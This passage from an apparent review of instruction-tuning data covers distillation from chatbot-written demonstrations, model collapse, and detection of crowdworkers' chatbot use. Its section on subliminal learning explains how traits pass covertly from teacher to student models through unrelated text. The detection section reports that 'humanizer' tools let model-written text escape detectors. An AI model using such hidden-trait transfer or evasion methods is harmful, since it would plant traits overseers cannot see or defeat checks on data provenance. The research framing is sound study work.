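Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply favouring longer answers. They forced rival models to write at least 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. This is a weak test, because a model that has finished its answer may only ramble. In a better test, they prompted a rival to write more, until its answers averaged 197 tokens against 184 for their own model, and their model still won. People told to ignore length also preferred their model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgements.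 The advantage of training on the long Alpaca answers therefore seems to be partly real.

### Selection studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work supports LIMA's claim that a small, selected set can beat a large one, but the papers select for different things. *The Harder The Better* (2025) chose examples for quality and difficulty, and training on 5% of the data beat training on all of it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) favoured examples that helped a model follow instructions on other, difficult tasks when placed in its prompt. Training on the best 10% beat the full dataset on nearly every test. Both results show that much of a dataset can be redundant or harmful, which is a broader problem than lazy writing.

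The gains can also be uneven. *ZGCM-1* (2026) filtered an open model's pool of about 2.08 million examples down to 1.145 million, and the average over six tests rose from 67.78 to 68.83. The rise came from one set of reasoning tasks, where the score increased by ten points. The average over the other five tests fell from 69.6 to 68.9, and one programming score dropped by more than six points.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four properties of training examples, including total length and the ratio of answer length to prompt length. For each property, they divided the examples into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each group. They did this with two base models and two datasets, for a total of 48 training runs. The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the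 most reliable guide to which group's model would best predict held-out answers.

The equal token counts improve on the 2024 comparison, in which 1,000 long answers contained more text than 1,000 short ones. Necula and colleagues suggest that models learn more from answers than from prompts, because the loss in this kind of training comes from the answer. But they ran each experiment only once, and the groups' scores from a language-model judge overlapped heavily. The main measure was perplexity, which had been a poor guide to quality in LIMA. The groups also contained different kinds of task. A multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer has a low ratio however carefully someone wrote it, so the result is weak evidence about short answers to questions that needed long ones.

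### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the effort people put into demonstrations and measured the effect on the trained model. The Stack Exchange comparison in LIMA varied length, style and popularity, but nobody knows how long the writers took. Dolly and OpenAssistant differ in prompts, size and writers as well as answer length. Malaviya and colleagues came closest when they trained models on the work of the writers who showed the most signs of low effort, but those models only answered multiple-choice questions.

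A direct test would randomly assign writers to two groups and give both the same prompts, one with a tight time limit and the other with ample paid time. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of the same model on each group's answers, have people rate the two models' answers blind, and compare scores both overall and for answers of similar length. They would also need to report the spread of scores, because a model that gives a thin answer three times in ten can still have a respectable average. Meta had part of what such a test needs in 2023, when it found that its models' performance varied with the vendor that supplied the demonstrations, but it published neither the comparison nor the vendors' working conditions.

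## What a model learns from demonstrations written by another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this deliberately, as a cheap way to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one. A developer who pays for human answers but receives a chatbot's is also distilling, without knowing it or having chosen the teacher. If the student learns from each writer's answers in proportion to their share of the data, it will write like the chatbot about as often as the chatbot's text appears there. Whether this makes the student worse depends on how the chatbot's answers compare with what people would have written.

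### Better answers

A chatbot's answer can be better than the one it replaces. In the summarising experiments on Prolific, summaries that the classifier labelled as model-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled as human. The keywords represent essential information, and an earlier study found that keeping them correlated closely with people's ratings of quality, though counting them doesn't detect false statements that use the right words. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports a similar gap when chatbot users were identified by their own admission or by strict heuristics, so the gap doesn't depend on the classifier.

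Models also seem to learn some skills more easily from other models than from people. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) fine-tuned two chat models on worked answers written by people, using up to 1,000 problems from each of five datasets. It then trained the same models on answers to the same problems written by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The table shows how many test problems one of the two chat models, Mistral 7B, got right.

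| Task | Trained on human answers (%) | Trained on GPT-4's answers (%) | Trained on Claude's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Algebra | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Common-sense questions | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |

The other student, Llama 2 13B, gained less, and on one programming test it did slightly worse after training on Claude's answers than on human ones. Training on human answers could also damage skills unrelated to the training task. Mistral solved 41.3% of the school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 25.8% after training on human answers to common-sense questions, and 46.2% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

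The obvious explanation is that chatbots explain their reasoning in more detail. Ren and colleagues propose a further one, which they call familiarity: a model learns better from text that it already finds likely. They measure this by the perplexity of an answer before fine-tuning, which comes from the loss $L$ and the number of tokens $n$:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/n}$$

The answer "Lima." in the earlier example had a loss of 1.02 over three tokens, so its perplexity is 1.40. The model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 1.4 equally likely options. For both students, answers by language models had lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions.

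To test whether detail alone explained the gains, the researchers asked GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step solutions to the algebra problems. The average solution grew from 329 to 452 tokens, but Mistral reached only 23.9% accuracy after training on the longer solutions, compared with 30.2% after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers. The researchers also had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into low-perplexity and high-perplexity sets. In all 12 comparisons, the model trained on the low-perplexity set scored higher, by 0.1 to 10.7 percentage points. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning, although a forced rewording may also be less clear.

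In the most telling test, Mistral rewrote the human answers in its own style without help from a stronger model, and the researchers discarded rewrites that reached the wrong result. Training on the remaining 73.7% of the school mathematics answers raised accuracy from 43.4% to 51.0%. On algebra, only 24% of the rewrites were correct, but training Mistral on them gave slightly higher accuracy than training it on the human answers to the same 240 problems (19.6% against 17.4%).

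Familiarity may matter outside mathematics too. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that summaries by Qwen3-14B trained small models better than summaries by legal experts or GPT-5-mini. The small models came from the same family as Qwen3-14B and had the lowest perplexity on its summaries. If familiarity is the reason, a teacher from another family would help less, even with better summaries.

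Familiar text also has a drawback for a developer who wants to change how a model writes, because it contains little that the model wouldn't have written anyway. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that models trained on real data were better at answering questions and completing stories than models trained on model-written data, even when the model-written data was more diverse. However, the study measured loss on test data, which presumably favours a model trained on text from the same source as the test data.

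A writer may also have a chatbot invent the prompts, and some evidence suggests this does more harm than having it write only the answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) mostly found better results when people wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers than when a model wrote both.

### Less variety

The summaries labelled as model-written in the Prolific experiments were also much more alike. The researchers used a measure of homogeneity from Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*. The score of a text $d$ on a topic $t$ is its average similarity to every other text on that topic:

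$$\mathrm{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1} \sum_{d' \in D_t,\; d' \neq d} \mathrm{sim}(d, d')$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of texts on the topic, and a whole collection's score is the average over its texts. Padmakumar and He measured similarity partly with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Yeast makes gas that lifts the dough" and "Yeast makes the dough rise" share the four words "yeast makes the dough". The usual version of Rouge-L divides twice that number by their combined length of 12 words, which gives a similarity of 0.67.

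Homogeneity was 45.6% for the summaries labelled as model-written and 27.1% for those labelled as human. Part of the gap may come from the better quality of the model-written summaries, since summaries that keep more of an abstract's keywords will share more words with each other. The classifier may also exaggerate the gap, because it picks out texts that resemble typical chatbot writing and could label a chatbot's more unusual answers as human.

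Padmakumar and He avoided the second problem by choosing which essays were written with a model. They had 38 experienced writers from Upwork produce 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, each on a different topic. Homogeneity, measured on the essays' key points, was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant.

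The increase is small compared with the one on Prolific, but people had still written about two thirds of each essay. Their text was as varied as before, and the loss of variety came from InstructGPT's sentences. GPT-3 contributed as much text without reducing variety. It had not been trained on human feedback, and the researchers suspect that this training makes a model's suggestions more alike.

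Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied how fine-tuning on other models' answers affects a model. They had language models answer the prompts in Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens, compared with 79 for the employees' answers, and varied less in wording. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the employees' answers, on answers from a single model or on answers from four models.

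The researchers measured how predictable the students' answers had become by calculating their perplexity under the original Llama model. For the smaller student, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on answers from one small model, 1.38 after training on answers from four small models, and 2.68 after training on answers from people. The single-source students were also worse at predicting human-written answers than the students with several sources. However, the single source was always a Llama model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having one teacher from the effect of a family of models learning from its own text.

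The variety of a student model's answers tends toward that of its training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. They prove that the difference in this probability between a model and its data can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that training can reduce. They also fine-tuned four models on people's survey answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents, and with enough data this ratio came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both toward the human level.

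This helps a developer with human data, but it also means that a student trained on a contaminated dataset will learn its narrower variety. Suppose people divide evenly among 20 ways of opening an answer, so that two answers open the same way 5% of the time. If 30% of the answers come from a chatbot that always uses one of these openings, two answers will match about 14% of the time, as if there were only seven openings. If the 30% comes equally from five chatbots, each always using a different opening, they will match only about 6% of the time, as if there were 16. The harm to variety therefore depends on both how many writers use a chatbot and whether they use the same one.

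### Style without the skill behind it

A model trained on another model's answers can imitate their style but still be much less accurate on factual questions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model helped, but training on more conversations didn't.

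One question was how two methods of reinforcement learning differ. ChatGPT's answer had an overview, a list and a summary, and was mostly correct. The student's answer had the same structure and tone, but its content was completely wrong. The crowdworkers may have missed such errors because they weren't experts or didn't take the time to check.

The result fits LIMA's claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style and format, but a student can sometimes learn a skill from its teacher. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 factual questions and answers instead of broad conversations, the student's accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. The mathematics gains that Ren and colleagues found also came from training on one kind of problem, with the working written out. In 2025, Schaffelder and Gatt pointed to highly capable models, including DeepSeek's, developed with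 the help of model-written data. Together, these results limit the 2023 finding to broad imitation by fairly weak models. In a contaminated dataset, chatbot answers scattered over many subjects would probably pass on mostly style, while a few thousand worked solutions to similar problems could pass on some skill.

The style of model-written demonstrations may come from another company's training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a Llama model continue scientific abstracts. The version with preference training used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the version without it. When people on Prolific compared pairs of abstracts, they chose the one with more such words 52.4% of the time. This slight preference suggests one way such habits arise, and it also means that people rating a student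 model's answers might not object to them.

### Mistakes and mistaken identity

A model trained on another model's answers can learn the mistakes in them. Ren and colleagues had Mistral answer common-sense questions, kept the responses with the right final choice, and trained Mistral on them. Its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on human answers. Many of the responses had reached the right choice through poor reasoning, which checking the final choice did not catch.

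A chatbot's mistakes may also be harder for a student model to average out. Ten people who answer a history question from memory may give several different wrong dates, but ten people who paste it into the same chatbot will often submit the same wrong one. Like a shared template, a shared error can become more common when the developer samples at a low temperature.

Chatbots normally name their developer when a user asks who made them. If a writer pastes such an answer into another company's dataset, training on it makes the student more likely to identify itself as the wrong chatbot. A handful of examples might be enough to cause this, because few other demonstrations are likely to deal with the question.

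If a model mistakenly introduces itself as another model, that is still weak evidence that contractors used a chatbot, because the model could have learned the claim from general training on web text. Gudibande and colleagues gathered roughly 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's writing from public sources without using OpenAI's service. The absence of this mistake doesn't prove much either, because a writer hiding their use of a chatbot will delete the sentence that names it.

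### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through text unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

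Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started training from different random parameters. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting point in the teacher's direction. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love owls acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the numbers. Most of the vector's effect on number sequences is specific to one model, which would explain why other models don't pick up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that teacher and student must share a starting point, and notes that paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

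Newer experiments show that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the students that favoured their teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

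| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

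Transfer also happens between different models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which is closer to a demonstration than a list of numbers is.

How far this applies to commercial training is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the opening instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. Nearly all these experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal.

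The risk therefore looks small when contractors use a competitor's chatbot. It is larger when they use the developer's own chatbot, as contractors on an OpenAI project would if they pasted prompts into ChatGPT, because the teacher and student may then share a base model. The new model could inherit quirks from the old one that the developer had hoped to remove, and nobody would find them by reading the demonstrations.

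### Repeated training on model output

People who worry about model-written training data often cite model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. In early collapse the models lose rare kinds of text, and in late collapse their output barely resembles the original data.

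Chance alone can start the loss of unusual approaches. If one answer in 1,000 takes an unusual approach, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample can't recover the approach, and more approaches disappear with each new sample.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters, training each new generation on text that the previous one had produced from Wikipedia articles. Later generations got worse at predicting the real articles and also produced strange text that the first model would never have written. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

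Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained small language models on children's stories, then had each generation write new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss on test stories rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. The original stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than from people, but the researchers got similar results with models of molecules. With images of faces, adding new images to the earlier ones only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

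They also proved the difference for a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every generation replaces the data, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations $n$. If the data accumulates, the extra error is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

and so never exceeds a fixed limit. The noise from each new generation matters less because it is a smaller part of a growing dataset.

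*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still end up worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but take the loss of rare kinds of data seriously.

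### Why a partly contaminated dataset is different

Fine-tuning once on a dataset with some chatbot answers differs from the collapse experiments. It involves only one generation, many of the answers still come from people, and the base model has already learned from a large amount of other text. The teacher may also be stronger than the student. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse depends on unstable sources, and that a model trained entirely on a stable model's output need not collapse.

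The remedy of keeping the real data doesn't fully apply here either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the whole original dataset and added model-written text to it. When a contractor submits a chatbot's answer instead of writing one, the developer has no human answer to keep for that prompt.

A loop could still form over several years if contractors use a developer's current chatbot to write demonstrations for its successor. Suppose a share $p$ of each new dataset comes from the previous model and the rest from people. Let $d$ be the distance between the current dataset and purely human answers, and suppose that training moves the model a further distance $e$ away, on a scale where such distances add up. The next dataset is then at a distance of $p(d+e)$, and over many rounds the distance settles at

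$$d = \frac{p\,e}{1-p}$$

With 30% contamination, the drift stops at 0.43 times the distance added in one round. With 90%, it stops at nine times that distance, and with no human answers it never stops. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows why a steady supply of fresh human answers limits the drift.

### What better scores can hide

Even if chatbot answers make a model better, the developer loses evidence of what people would have written. The original purpose of the summarising task was to study what people leave out, and a chatbot's more complete summary doesn't help with that. A developer may likewise hire nurses to learn how they explain a diagnosis, including explanations that only a few of them would give. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* warns that such rare responses may be lost even if a chatbot reproduces the average response well.

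Human answers also serve as a standard for judging models. Meta's developers evaluated their fine-tuned Llama 2 model by comparing its answers with handwritten ones, but such a comparison means little if a chatbot also wrote the supposedly human answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that data untouched by language models has become hard to find, although many measures of quality and diversity need it as a reference.

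Contaminated test data can make a model look better when it hasn't changed. In Schaffelder and Gatt's study, the smaller Llama model had a median perplexity of 7.04 on human answers and 2.60 on answers by other language models. If all answers were equally long and had these typical values, replacing 30% of the human answers in a test set with model-written ones would lower the model's overall perplexity from 7.04 to about 5.2.

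A developer who deliberately distils knows which model wrote each answer, and can remove a teacher's answers if that teacher turns out to have a fault. If contractors secretly used chatbots, the developer doesn't know which answers to remove, which chatbots wrote them, or whether any of those chatbots shares a base model with the student.

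## Detecting low-effort and model-written submissions

Collectors who want to keep chatbot answers out of a dataset can look for them by examining how a worker behaved while writing, comparing different workers' answers, or analysing the text itself. A sign of low effort doesn't necessarily mean the worker used a chatbot, and someone can use a chatbot and still put in a lot of work.

### Time, keystrokes and pasting

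Many collectors check completion times. Someone who submits 200 words after 40 seconds can't have composed them, but could have copied them from a website instead of a chatbot. Slow workers may also have used a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, and it may partly reflect the platform, since most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk. Still, a speed check alone would have missed many of them.

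A script on the page can also log typing, pasting and switches to other windows. A single paste is weak evidence on its own, since 30.7% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something. The pasted text can be stronger evidence. One participant pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's website, and deleted those words before submitting.

Window switches were a weak signal. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This rule agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. Their figures imply that it flagged 24 of the 46 participants whom the main rules flagged, and 18 of the other 153. Nobody knows how many of the 46 had used a chatbot.

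Researchers using Prolific can turn on a check that combines signals such as pasting and window switching. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, 98.7% of the check's flags were correct in testing. Prolific warns against using it when participants need to look things up, because honest workers then paste and switch windows too. Many commercial writing tasks involve research, so the check is unsuitable for them.

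Workers can also evade keystroke logging. In one of Xu and Malkin's experiments, 13.7% of responses arrived with no keystroke data, possibly because participants had disabled the script. An AI agent the researchers tested filled in text without triggering any keyboard events. Missing data is suspicious, but a worker who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves a normal-looking log. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* suggests recording how long a writer holds down each key and how often they use backspace. Someone copying from another window probably makes fewer revisions than someone composing, though good typists may also make few.

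### Comparing answers

Workers who paste the same question into a chatbot tend to submit similar answers. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected of using a chatbot named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Naming a scientist was therefore a strong sign of chatbot use in this survey, but checking for this answer alone would have missed the other 30 suspects.

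Similar answers, like formulaic writing, can have innocent causes. On many demonstration projects, only one person answers each prompt, so the collector can compare that answer only with a chatbot's.

People who read the answers can notice things that a simple rule misses. Xu and Malkin had two raters judge the responses. The raters cleared 11 participants whom the behavioural rules had flagged and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged. Xu and Malkin expect readers to do worse once workers learn to ask chatbots for less polished text.

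### General detectors

A general detector is a program meant to recognise model-written text on any subject. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, while others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and model writing. They usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as model-written.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. A careful user runs the detector on texts known to be human-written and sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them exceed it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses this method but finds that the constant arrival of new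 models undermines screening.

Detectors can be very inaccurate without this step. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors at their standard settings on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, and another, Binoculars, flagged almost none.

The best current tools rarely flag ordinary English prose by mistake. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only the commercial detector Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that a newer version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model simply prompted for a judgement, flagged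 one. Each recognised 97% of fully model-written texts. One of the 2026 study's researchers works for Pangram, but the company's interest can't explain Gemini's similar result.

These texts averaged 751 words, whereas the median demonstration for InstructGPT was a few dozen words at most. Short texts contain less evidence for a detector to use. The Decoder reports that in Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram still did well on very short samples, but two other commercial tools, GPTZero and Originality.ai, performed poorly on them.

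Detection results for English text may not hold for other languages. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles and ZeroGPT flagged 38%. Detectors can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles as human after Pangram had labelled all 500 as AI-generated.

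### Classifiers trained for one task

A general detector is usually given a text without its prompt, so it has to rely on features that distinguish model writing on every subject. A collector who has many human and chatbot answers to the same prompt can also use clues specific to that prompt. If chatbots nearly always compare the gas in rising bread to tiny balloons and people seldom do, the comparison is good evidence that a chatbot wrote the answer, though it would be useless for judging a legal summary.

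The classifier in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* was trained on human summaries from 2019 and chatbot summaries of the same texts. A developer with thousands of new prompts can easily generate chatbot answers, but has no such archive of human ones. It could pay a few people to write answers under supervision and use those to train a classifier. For prompts these people didn't answer, the classifier would have to rely on broader clues, as a general detector does. It would also need new examples whenever workers switched to a new chatbot.

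### Edited and co-written text

Detectors of both kinds usually learn from texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, so neither label quite fits an answer that a person drafted and a chatbot polished. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. In a smaller sample, leading models recognised 77% to 81% of such texts. The researchers left Pangram out of this comparison because it applies its AI label only above a certain amount of editing.

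Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. When they ran these and other AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises model-written text, more than 96% escaped detection. A worker who has a chatbot polish their own paragraph may therefore be more likely to be caught than one who generates a whole answer and disguises it.

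The model in this experiment was free to rewrite whole sentences, so detectors might flag fewer texts after simple grammar correction. But *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that even "extremely minor" edits by an older model led Pangram to flag 43% of texts and GPTZero 65%. Such a flag may correctly identify a breach if the project bans all AI help, but it isn't evidence that the writer made little effort.

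### What a flag is worth

Suppose a collector receives 1,000 texts, of which models wrote 150 and people wrote 850. A detector that catches 80% of the model-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would flag 120 model-written texts and about 43 human ones, so roughly one flag in four would be wrong.

With $\pi$ again for the true share of model-written texts, and $t$ and $f$ for the true and false positive rates, the probability that a flag is right is

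$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows this probability for a detector that catches 80% of model-written texts.

| Share of texts written by models | False positive rate 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 61.8% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 73.8% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 91.4% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

The same formula applies to Prolific's figure of 98.7%. In a study where hardly anyone uses a chatbot, a smaller share of the check's flags will be correct than in a test where many do.

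Requiring two signals reduces wrong flags. If a second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, both checks will flag 96 model-written texts and only about two human-written ones. But the collector will miss 54 model-written texts instead of 30. Two text detectors may well make mistakes on the same writers, so a detector and a paste log are probably a better pair.

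A detector that is too inaccurate for punishing people can still be useful for cleaning data. If the collector in the example discards all the flagged texts, the model-written share falls from 15% to 3.6%, but the collector also loses 5% of the human texts. Those human texts won't be a random sample, because they come from people whose writing resembles a model's.

### What researchers do in practice

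Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of whom work on language technology. Of these, 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 of them had observed workers using language models. The share of studies affected could differ from 44%, because some researchers may not have looked for model use and those worried about it may have been more likely to take part. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had observed it.

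The 44 researchers could name more than one sign that had made them suspect a language model:

| Sign | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| High similarity between workers | 14 |
| Formatting marks left in the text | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 13 |
| A worker said so | 9 |
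| An automated detector | 5 |

Most of these signs require subjective judgement. Formatting marks, such as the asterisks that indicate bold text in chatbot output, are more concrete, but a worker can easily delete them.

Before collecting their data, 41 of the 44 expected that workers might use models, and 31 of them took precautions. Twenty-one warned workers, 19 added attention checks, ten disabled copying and pasting, and six used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs. Half of the ten who expected the problem but took no precautions said they didn't know what to do.

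After finding suspect text, 25 researchers excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis and six kept it without special treatment. Some did more than one. Besides rejecting submissions and blocking workers, seven researchers reported workers to the platform, seven withheld payment and seven confronted them.

The survey also asked when it is acceptable for crowdworkers to use a language model. Of the 120 people who answered, 14 said never, 61 described cases where some help might be acceptable, and 40 mentioned studies where using a model was part of the research.

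### Scoring workers without known answers

Peer prediction scores workers when the collector doesn't know the right answers. It rewards a worker for agreeing with others on the same question, then subtracts the agreement expected between answers to different questions. Without the subtraction, workers labelling mostly harmless comments could score well by always answering "not toxic".

The method fails if many workers copy from the same chatbot, because they agree with one another even when the chatbot is wrong. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this by having the collector ask a model the same questions. They then compare workers' answers only across questions on which the model gave the same answer. For worker $i$ and a randomly chosen peer $j$, the score is the average of

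$$T(x_{i,q}, x_{j,q}, k) - T(x_{i,q}, x_{j,q'}, k)$$

Here $x_{i,q}$ is the worker's answer to question $q$, $q'$ is a different question the peer answered, and $k$ is the model's answer to both questions. $T$ is 1 if the two workers' answers occur together more often than chance would predict among questions the model answered with $k$, and 0 otherwise. For yes-or-no questions, $T$ is usually 1 when the answers match.

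Suppose half the comments in a collection are toxic, and careful workers judge 90% of comments correctly while the model judges 80% correctly, each equally accurate on toxic and harmless comments. The table shows the average score for each pair of workers if copiers give exactly the same answers as the collector's model.

| Pair of workers | Ordinary peer prediction | Allowing for the model's answers |
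|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One careful worker, one copier | 0.24 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary method, two workers who copy a model's answers outscore two careful workers. With the correction, the copiers score zero, because they always agree when the model's answer is held fixed, whether they are answering the same question or different ones.

In practice a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so copiers may still agree in ways that the collector's sample doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly two sets of answers, $A$ and $B$, remain related once the collector's model answers $Z$ are known:

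$$I(A;B \mid Z) = \sum_z P(z) \sum_{a,b} \left| P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)P(b \mid z) \right|$$

Let $X_i$ and $X_j$ be two workers' careful answers, and $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ the answers they could copy from a model. The method can identify workers who copy or guess on some or all questions if

$$I(X_i;X_j \mid Z) > \max\big(I(Z_i;Z_j \mid Z),\; I(Z_i;X_j \mid Z)\big)$$

In other words, after accounting for what the collector's model explains, careful workers must have more in common with each other than copiers have with anyone. The proof also assumes that the questions are of a similar kind and that several workers answer each one. Guarding against people who work out their own answer and then strategically combine it with the model's requires the much stronger assumption that $Z$ explains nearly all of the copied answers' relation to the truth and to each other.

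Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions on crowdworkers' labels for toxic comments and their preferences between chatbot answers. The stronger assumption failed, but the weaker one generally held when the copiers and the collector used the same model, except for GPT-4's preferences.

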